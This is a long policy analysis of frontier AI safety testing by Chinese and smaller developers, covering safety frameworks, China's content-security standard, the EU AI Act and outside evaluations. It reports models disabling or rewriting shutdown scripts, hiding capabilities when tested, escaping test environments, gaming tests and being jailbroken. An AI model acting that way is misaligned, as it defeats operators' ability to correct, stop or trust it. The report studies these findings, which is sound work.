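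Smaller developers can at least write a safety framework. Cohere, a Canadian company founded in 2019 that sells language models to businesses, has one. So does G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, although its links to the state make it less typical of small companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, including these two, against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

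These scores measure a company's written commitments. They do not show whether Cohere or G42 ran any of the tests or followed its own rules. Cohere's policy also contained few of the commitments that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Mistral clearly could have written a policy too, but the existence of Cohere's does not show that Mistral could easily have run a serious testing programme.

The detailed scores help show whether companies lack knowledge or commitment. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance rules from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development.

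The median company scored only 20% for governance. More than half of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for the risk officer, the same as Microsoft, because all three mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Naming a responsible executive takes no knowledge of virology and very little money, so size and wealth can't explain much of this gap.

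### What Chinese developers have already shown they can do

Wealth may not lead a developer to do more safety work. Alibaba is wealthy and by far the oldest company in the table, yet it published no dangerous-capability results for Qwen 3.5 Max.

Alibaba's models do very well on another kind of safety test. In results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026, Qwen3.6 scored 98% on HELM Safety, a group of five public tests of harmful, biased and deceptive output. OpenAI's model scored 97% and Anthropic's 96%. Differences this small mean little, but Alibaba evidently has people who know how to make a model refuse harmful requests. Chinese rules require companies to control harmful output, and customers notice when a chatbot produces it, but neither gives Alibaba much reason to measure whether Qwen could help with a pathogen.

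Z.ai came close to a safety evaluation of GLM-5 without carrying one out. It reported that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, the set of known software flaws on which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, so it had the software, computing power and staff to run one of the main tests. But it presented the result as a measure of ability and did not explain what it meant for the safety of a release. Z.ai still needed to elicit the model's full ability, set a limit and decide what to do if the model exceeded it. Some of that takes experience, but Z.ai was seven years old in 2026 and had promised in Seoul to set such limits.

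In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest judged that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They called compliance elsewhere patchy.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory had done much of what the companies had not. In July 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. They also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models with the same British software that xAI used for Grok 4, and published the results. According to Elmgren and colleagues, Chinese researchers had previously done little on strategic deception or the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and the field was still far less developed in China than in America and Britain.

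The laboratory did this five months before DeepSeek released V3.2, so being in China did not make it impossible. This does not show that DeepSeek's own staff had the skills. The laboratory also has different incentives, since it has public backing and studying AI risk is part of its job. A test that delays a commercial launch may harm DeepSeek far more than it would a research institute.

DeepSeek's own framework followed almost a year and a half later. 刘 reports that it sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with what others have already released, and that a model in the lowest tier needs only the ordinary safety assessment. This method takes a follower little work, because measuring whether a rival's model is stronger is easier than estimating how much harm a model could do. Stelling and colleagues found the same approach in several earlier frameworks and warned that it could let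 standards fall across the industry. If a rival releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model may move into a lower tier without being any safer.

### Lapses at experienced laboratories

In early February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, pointed out that the tool gave the public its first access to the full version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had promised to publish safety results for all significant new public releases, so the omission appeared to break that promise.

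OpenAI published a system card for Deep Research on 25 February, about three weeks after the launch. The company plainly knew how to test the model and write up the results. It had thousands of employees and an established format for system cards, and three days before the launch it had released o3-mini with risk ratings, including "Medium" for autonomy. It might have argued that Deep Research was a new product rather than a new model, and at first only customers paying $200 a month could use it.

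OpenAI launched Deep Research, a strong model, without its safety results, so a missing card from Moonshot AI or Mistral does not prove that the company was unable to produce one. The companies' records still differ, because OpenAI had published detailed cards before Deep Research and soon published the missing one, while some followers have left cards unpublished for several releases.

The leading laboratories have also stopped or weakened other safety measures. Anthropic ran controlled trials of whether Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with biological work, including one in which experts planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus. It did not repeat them for Opus 4.7, which it judged similar to the older model in other respects, so new trials might have added little. OpenAI has mentioned no such trial since GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of the nine companies is known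 to have commissioned an independent review of its internal safety evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might carry on.

Wealth may help developers more with the cost of delaying a model than with the cost of testing it. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. A company with large revenues can bear a two-month delay much more easily than one that needs its next model to attract customers. In 2025, xAI could probably have afforded to hold back Grok 4 for the six weeks it took to publish its model card.

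## Tests that law requires and tests that are voluntary

Alibaba's models do very well on refusal tests, yet the company publishes no dangerous-capability results. Its age and wealth can't explain this difference, but the law may explain part of it. Chinese rules require companies to test what a public chatbot says, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities have mostly been voluntary. A company that does the required tests well and omits the voluntary ones can evidently organise testing, although it may lack the knowledge that a particular test needs.

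### What a company must do before it opens a chatbot in China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern AI services directly, while technical documents supply the practical details, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The current document is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, available in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Interim Measures require a safety assessment and a filing for any public service that can influence public opinion. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but it exists partly to support those filings, so a company that ignores it puts its launch at risk.

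Content-security testing under the standard starts with the training data. The company samples each source and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters everything it has collected. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable.

Next, the company writes test questions on 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include calls to overthrow the state but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as their privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers, which matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

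| What the company tests | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers to risky questions are acceptable | 2,000 in the bank; people check 1,000 answers and software checks 1,000 | 90% in each check |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 in the bank; people check 300 answers | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 500 in the bank; people check 300 answers | No more than 5% refused |

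The harmless questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, religion and gender, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. Filters on the website don't help the company reach the 90% mark either, because the mark applies to the model's unprocessed output. The company must add new questions at least once a month and repeat the assessment after every important update to the model. It also needs staff to monitor the service once the service is open.

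The company files the service with the cyberspace regulator, which does not have to rely on the company's figures. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that the regulator has itself tested Chinese models with questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

One person could do the checking in about three weeks. At two minutes each, the 1,600 answers that people must check would take about 53 hours, and 4,000 pieces of training text at a minute each would take another 67. Writing 3,000 good questions and keeping the records takes longer. A company with fifty employees could manage all of this, and the main expertise it needs is in Chinese law and politics.

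### How quickly young companies complied

In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They released several major products once the rules were in force. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and MiniMax opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. MiniMax was less than two years old. A draft of the rules had been public since April, so both companies had at least four months to prepare.

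DeepSeek has also been through the process, since its V3 and R1 models share an entry in the official register. The entry doesn't show how long the assessment took or whether the regulator sent anything back. DeepSeek was also one of 41 organisations that drafted the current standard, alongside MiniMax, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business. With so many organisations involved, each company may have sent only one employee to a few meetings. Still, DeepSeek already had somebody who could take part, though it was less than two years old when the standard came out in April 2025.

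This record fits the choice explanation well, which predicts that companies will comply quickly but do no more than the law requires. A Chinese company that skips content-security testing may not be able to open its service, a far larger penalty than most fines. The companies have mostly published very little beyond what is required.

The testing that the law required was fairly easy. Chinese internet companies have had to moderate users' posts for many years, so a new developer could hire people who already knew what the authorities would object to. China had no comparable pool of people with experience testing whether a model can help someone make a virus. The companies' speed in 2023 shows that they could build a testing routine despite being new, but it is not evidence that they could have produced a sound biological evaluation in four months.

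### What content-security testing does not measure

The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A request for help with a nerve agent might count as terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws", but the assessor would only have to decide whether the model's answer was acceptable. An assessor can recognise a refusal without the chemistry knowledge needed to judge whether the instructions would work.

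The pass marks are also unsuitable for rare but very serious harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, although 90% is reasonable for rude or biased answers. Suppose a company includes only the minimum number of questions on terrorism, which is 50 of the 2,000 risky questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. A model that fails all of these and answers everything else correctly would score 97.5% on the risky questions and 96% on refusals, so it would pass both tests.

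The rules cover services but not the release of model weights. In late 2025, AI Safety in China described a *Science* article by Chinese legal scholars and company staff, including DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing. According to the article, Chinese regulation exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. The testing rules therefore apply to DeepSeek's online chatbot but not to the model weights that anyone can download.

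Wu and his co-authors did not think this was good enough for the most capable models. They warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, suggested more caution and urged Chinese developers to show more evidence of their safety measures. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek released V3.2 without safety results. The article is evidence that someone at DeepSeek knew what outsiders wanted to see, although it was one employee's work and not company policy. A Wu Shaoqing, probably the same person, is also among the main drafters of the content standard.

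Testers have found weaker safeguards outside the required categories. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models it evaluated had insufficient protection against misuse for cyberattacks.

### A safer R1 from Huawei and Zhejiang University

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 retrained to meet China's content rules. DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved, according to Jackson. Huawei and the university could retrain the model without DeepSeek's help because R1's weights were public. Huawei's cloud business and Zhejiang University had both helped draft the content standard, so they knew in detail what an assessor would look for.

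Their engineers claimed that the new model blocked nearly 100% of harmful requests in 14 common categories, including politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal acts. They also said it scored within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematical reasoning. If those figures are right, making a model refuse ordinary harmful requests reduces its ability very little, and a university and an equipment manufacturer can do the work on someone else's model within eight months of its release. DeepSeek could have hired people with the same skills or asked either organisation for help.

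The model did much worse against jailbreaks, blocking only a little over 40% of attempts when testers disguised a request as role-play or in code. One would expect this gap if the engineers concentrated on the plain questions that content-security testing mostly requires. People who want help with a serious crime are the users most likely to disguise their requests. All these figures come from Huawei and the university, and none of them measures whether the model can help with a biological weapon.

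R1-Safe also does little to protect anyone from the original R1, which remains available. A company that has to satisfy Chinese regulators has a reason to choose R1-Safe, but a criminal will download the original.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to testing whether followers can do the harder work, because it covers dangers the Chinese standard omits. If a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025 and also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU.

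The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it obeys the Act. A signatory writes a safety framework, sets its limits, tests each model against them and reports to the EU's AI Office before release. METR's (2025) example framework, based mainly on the Code, lists four main risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Testing for all four requires more than a list of forbidden topics.

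A fast follower that trains efficiently can build a strong model without automatically falling under these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and DeepSeek's later models may well exceed it.

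Smaller companies get only modest relief. The Act envisages simpler ways for them to comply, and the Code lets them ask the AI Office for support, but they still have to evaluate a model that poses a systemic risk. The EU normally counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees, and by the latest outside estimates of its staff, DeepSeek would no longer qualify. The Code also lets a signatory go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searched early, couldn't find one, and takes the added uncertainty into account.

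The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four risks and the most technically demanding tests, and not the chapters on copyright and transparency. This choice suggests that xAI was not mainly worried about lacking testing expertise.

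Mistral's signature is harder to interpret because the company had still not published a framework by June 2026. This may not break the Code, which has signatories give most documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. European law may therefore lead to much testing that the public never sees.

The Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, so companies risked little by doing little in the first year. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, based on its 2025 revenue, the maximum would be €15m, about three times the cost of the minimal testing programme estimated earlier. xAI adopted the Code's terms in its framework about a month before the deadline, which suggests that the threat of fines had some effect on documents. Its effect on the quality of tests will take longer to appear, in part because models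 released before August 2025, such as Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

### China's Framework 3.0 and the risks it names

Chinese officials have also begun to describe frontier risks in detail. TC260, the standards committee responsible for the content standard, released a new governance framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, released in September 2024, described loss of control as a possibility for future AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some loss of control as having already happened.

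TC260 cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI lets people launch complex cyberattacks using ordinary language, and that models may begin to improve themselves faster than humans can foresee or control. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot then repair every copy. A month later, Fangcun AI found the shutdown problem in a DeepSeek model.

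In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explains that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, though regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. He adds that companies that follow it may gain their customers' trust. A Chinese developer that ignores the passages on deceptive models therefore takes some risk with its regulator, but it doesn't risk having its launch blocked, as it would if it broke the content rules. DeepSeek published its own risk policy less than three months after the framework came out, although the timing alone doesn't show that the framework led to the policy.

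Binding rules may follow. CNA reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. The content rules took effect as a national standard 21 months after TC260 issued the technical document behind them in February 2024. If that pace is a rough guide, requirements based on Framework 3.0 would take effect in mid-2028. They could come sooner for agents, which already worry officials, and later for other risks. In late 2025 the think tank that tested the coding models still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

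### Whether legal duties produce tests or paperwork

Critics can reasonably argue that a company without a virologist will respond to a legal duty to test by producing documents, because the law can't supply the missing expertise. Such documents are easy to produce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain document of sample wording with placeholders, written for an imaginary developer. METR published it to help, but a company could fill in the placeholders within days and have something that looked much like a European safety framework without having tested anything.

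Parts of the Chinese standard have the same weakness. To assess whether a company looks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), the assessor reads the company's technical plans and checks that it has records of searching, which even a poor search would produce. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

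Wang Zhiwei, who works at the technical centre of China's cyberspace regulator, said in September 2026 that routine specialist testing for poisoned training data, backdoors and the strength of safeguards was still missing, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The Interim Measures had taken effect three years earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes the science of measuring AI safety as immature, in China and elsewhere. A legal duty to test can't produce much more than paperwork if no reliable test exists.

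The 90% and 95% pass marks are different because they depend on whether a model gives acceptable answers, and the regulator can ask its own questions. Having to reach them has probably changed how Chinese models behave. Alibaba scores high on public refusal tests that no Chinese law requires, which suggests that some of the skill carries over.

TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies advise companies to set up response teams, hold drills and keep their test libraries up to date. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines mention cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. But a company that follows them will have people on call and a procedure for withdrawing a service, both of which it will need if a biological or cyber test gives an alarming result.

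Companies would have less reason to respond to testing requirements with paperwork if regulators judged them on what their tests detect. To check a company's search for backdoors, for example, an assessor could plant one in a copy of the model and see whether the company's team finds it.

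## What changed when outside reviewers, evaluators and advisers were involved

Chinese law does not yet require tests for dangerous capabilities, but several Chinese developers have begun involving outsiders in their safety work. *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper with safety results in September 2025, and in the second half of 2026 Z.ai, Tencent and DeepSeek worked with outside safety organisations. The outsiders mostly supplied tests and advice. The companies also delayed a release of weights, left hacking material out of training data and wrote a release policy, and probably could have taken most of these steps without help.

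### DeepSeek's R1 paper in *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 and its weights in January 2025. The *Nature* version of the R1 paper came with a supplement, which Stanford CRFM cites in its record of DeepSeek's disclosures. According to *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an online summary of the safety material, DeepSeek tested the model on six standard safety benchmarks and on its own questions covering 28 kinds of harm. DeepSeek found R1 about as safe as leading models on the general benchmarks, with a remaining weakness in protecting intellectual property. These tests resemble content-security testing more than dangerous-capability evaluation.

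A journal can ask for missing evidence and refuse a paper that lacks it. The safety results in the finished paper show that DeepSeek had people who could run such tests and write them up, but not whether including the results was the company's own idea.

DeepSeek also knew that its model was easy to jailbreak. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article from the China Media Project, a research group, notes that DeepSeek's own figures show a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as for comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. So when a DeepSeek model was still weak against jailbreaks a year later, it wasn't because the company didn't know about the problem.

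DeepSeek said a "risk control system" around the model dealt with the problem. The system combines keyword filters with a second model that reviews risky conversations. The China Media Project nevertheless got instructions for making explosives and poisons from DeepSeek's website in about five minutes. This was an informal test, so it shows that users can get past the system but not how often they succeed.

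DeepSeek published the results in *Nature* eight months after it released R1's weights, too late to affect that release. Whatever its reason for publishing them, it did not include similar results in the card for V3.2 three months later.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

In July 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, defended open release in a staff memo. According to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, he argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks, citing safety. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that Z.ai would release the weights on Friday, 28 August.

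In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that Z.ai was, to the best of their knowledge, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying the release of model weights. The decision to delay appears to have been Z.ai's own.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the training becomes part of the model's weights. Anthropic, a competitor, later reported that relatively simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

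The delay gave defenders two weeks to prepare, probably too little time for a hospital or a small software company to do much. Delaying also took very little expertise, so it is better evidence that Z.ai was willing to make a sacrifice than that it had gained new skills.

Z.ai had good reason to expect questions about GLM-5.3. On 17 July, CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, had published an evaluation of the previous model, GLM-5.2, which had strong cyber results. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested (NIST, 2026).

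In September, Z.ai and Concordia AI developed a risk-management framework for open-weight models, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes the joint work as checking the risks of Z.ai's models, which could mean that they tested the models as well as writing the framework. The framework came after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so at most a draft could have guided the decision to release them.

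Concordia AI's help may have removed a real obstacle for Z.ai, which had published no framework by June 2026. But Z.ai could have asked for help much sooner after its promise in Seoul in 2024.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model in August 2026. The model card, *Hy4 Preview*, has sections on benchmarks, known limitations and deployment, among others, but none on safety. Tencent said much more about safety when it released the full model on 4 November.

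Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. This suits an open-weight model better than a filter does, because downloaded copies also lack that knowledge. Someone could still train a copy on hacking material, and attackers could also use the model's ability to find flaws.

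Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent also said the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* adds that Hy4 has extensive knowledge of biology but is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments.

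Two outside organisations, the Israeli-American start-up Alice and Fangcun AI, also assessed the model's risks before the release of its weights, according to Báo Mới. Fangcun AI had tested a DeepSeek model in October. They were involved early enough for a bad result to stop Tencent from publishing the weights. However, the findings Tencent announced on 4 November came from its internal teams, so they don't show what the outside organisations added. Tencent said it would publish a report on its safety testing with the weights.

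Tencent is a large company with its own security specialists, so it probably did not need Alice or Fangcun to run basic cyber tests. A second opinion may have been more useful for reassuring customers and officials. In October, Tencent had disclosed that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said that agents linked to its cloud business had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised stronger controls.

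### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed outside evaluation that a Chinese developer has commissioned is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. DeepSeek paid a fee that the two organisations had agreed on in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome.

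Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. It used an API, which let it send requests and read answers but not inspect the model's internal workings. It compared the model with its April predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Area | Main finding for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
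| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but is not the strongest of the tested models in reasoning or in knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but still clearly less than other models |
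| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

The dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek's model were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Its safety had improved substantially since April. DeepSeek made those improvements before Concordia AI published anything about the model, although the two organisations have a cooperation agreement and may have exchanged advice earlier.

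When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so the model was considerably safer on a service with guardrails than as a downloaded copy. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia AI tested.

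Some of the results need caution because the model often recognised that it was being tested, especially in two well-known tests, one on acting against an operator's interests and one on resisting shutdown. The model also sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia AI checked the test logs for this behaviour because it can make a model seem more capable than it is.

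API access also limits what evaluators can learn about an open-weight model. Concordia AI checked whether refusals had lowered the model's scores, but black-box testing does not include the kind of retraining that OpenAI did on gpt-oss. The capability results are therefore better read as what a user could get from the model as released than as the most anyone could get from it.

The evaluation came out more than three months after DeepSeek released the model in August, too late to inform the decision to publish the weights. By then DeepSeek had also released a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times, citing Fangcun, reports that this was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform for accessing AI models, in the week after its release. The evaluation can still help cloud companies that run V4 Pro decide which guardrails to add, and it gives DeepSeek a list of problems to fix in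 its next model.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程茜, 2026) reports that, for each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. DeepSeek then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and how much the model would add to existing risks.

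The results place the model in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek sets the tier for each risk separately. A model that trails in general ability can therefore still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
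| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies safeguards (preferably ones that last after release) and considers a staged release; the ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis leaves a documented margin of safety below the red lines; the ethics committee approves |

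Yicai Global describes the frontier level, L3, as covering models available only under controlled conditions. If that is right, DeepSeek will seldom have a model in L3, but it often competes for the lead among open-weight models, so L2 could matter a good deal.

V4 Pro shows how much the tiers depend on timing. Concordia AI found it weaker than the best open-weight models in every area, which seems to place it in L1. But that comparison included GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai did not publish until 28 August. If the "0813" in V4 Pro's name is its release date, DeepSeek would have had to compare it with a weaker set of open models and might have reached a different tier. Z.ai's release raised the level that DeepSeek's next model can reach before the stricter rules apply.

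According to TechNode, all candidates for open release must be tested without service filters, whereas 程茜 lists this testing among the conditions for L2. If the requirement applied only to L2, a model could be released as L1 without anyone having tested the version people download.

The red lines are vague. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion, so two experts could disagree about whether a model has a margin of safety. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as writing that under the L3 rule it may stop the release of a model's weights if no margin exists, while TechNode and 程茜 describe a ban. Inc. Russia reports that in such a case the company could delay the model, replace it with another version or limit some of its abilities.

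Exame points out that approval for the website or API does not extend to the weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to an L3 model without releasing its weights, which makes withholding them less costly.

A chairperson and two vice-chairs lead the ethics committee that oversees this work. The committee may know the models well, but its members work for the company whose launch it might delay.

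The policy's most useful promise for outsiders is that DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to 程茜, the card will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risks covered, and summarise the results and the reasons for release. It will also include the results of any outside evaluation. A card with no safety results would break this promise.

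Most of the policy remains to be shown in practice.

| What DeepSeek promises | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Evaluation in four risk areas before release | Concordia AI covered these areas for one model, more than three months after its release |
| Tests without service filters | Concordia AI ran tests without guardrails on that model |
| Approval by an ethics committee for L2 and L3 | DeepSeek says the committee exists |
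| A model card with safety results and reasons for release | R1 had safety results in *Nature*; V3.2's card mentioned no safety evaluation |
| No release of weights without a margin of safety in L3 | DeepSeek has not announced that it is closing any particular model |

### Why the developers changed course

New expertise is one possible reason for the change. Concordia AI brought experience that DeepSeek may have lacked, especially in biological and chemical testing. It runs a platform that monitors frontier risks across many models, and the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of external evaluators. But running the evaluation's tests takes quite different skills from deciding to write a policy. For example, DeepSeek could have promised years ago to publish a model card with every release, which requires no expertise in biology.

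The new policy also can't be a response to the published evaluation alone, because a week is very little time to write such a policy and set up a committee. DeepSeek may have learned from the testing while it was under way, but it probably commissioned the evaluation and began the policy as parts of the same plan.

Increased model capability explains Z.ai's behaviour better than DeepSeek's. Z.ai delayed a model that it presented as a rival to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was behind the leaders in all five areas, so the company could easily have argued that the model added little danger. Still, V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biological tests, and DeepSeek presumably expects its next models to be stronger.

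European law may have influenced the wording of DeepSeek's policy. "Systemic risk" is the term in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek's four areas also closely match the four main risks in METR's example framework, which METR based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, though DeepSeek leaves out the radiological and nuclear risks that METR groups with chemical and biological ones. A similar list of risks doesn't mean that DeepSeek meets its European duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

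It is also unclear how far those duties apply to a follower. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter say in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they assumed only about five to 15 companies would fall under the rules on systemic risk, because the definition concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Concordia AI's results suggest that V4 Pro did not match them. DeepSeek may have used European terms simply because evaluators and customers already knew them.

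Domestic pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. Actualno calls the policy a direct consequence of the change in Chinese attitudes, which fits with its release soon after TC260's new framework. DeepSeek's rivals had also acted first. Z.ai had delayed releasing its weights, Moonshot AI had restricted offensive cyber use and Tencent had invited outside testers, so by November DeepSeek would have stood out if it had done nothing.

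Several companies changed within four months, so they were probably responding to something they had in common rather than each acquiring the necessary expertise independently. The cause could have been political or commercial pressure, or the growing supply of outside help. Concordia AI worked with both Z.ai and DeepSeek, and had agreements with MiniMax and Huawei. If the supply of help was decisive, the companies would probably have approached such organisations earlier and found no one available. But Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had published a framework and test results in July 2025, more than a year before DeepSeek's evaluation. Pressure therefore seems to explain the timing better, while outside expertise probably improved the tests.

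### Payment, access and learning

An evaluator that depends on the company it tests has a reason to be lenient. Researchers have studied this problem by changing who paid the auditors of Indian factories. Under DeepSeek's contract, a bad result could not reduce Concordia AI's fee, and DeepSeek could not suppress the result. This deals with the most obvious part of the problem, but Concordia AI could still hope for further work. It also had ties to both DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models, so it had reasons not to offend either company.

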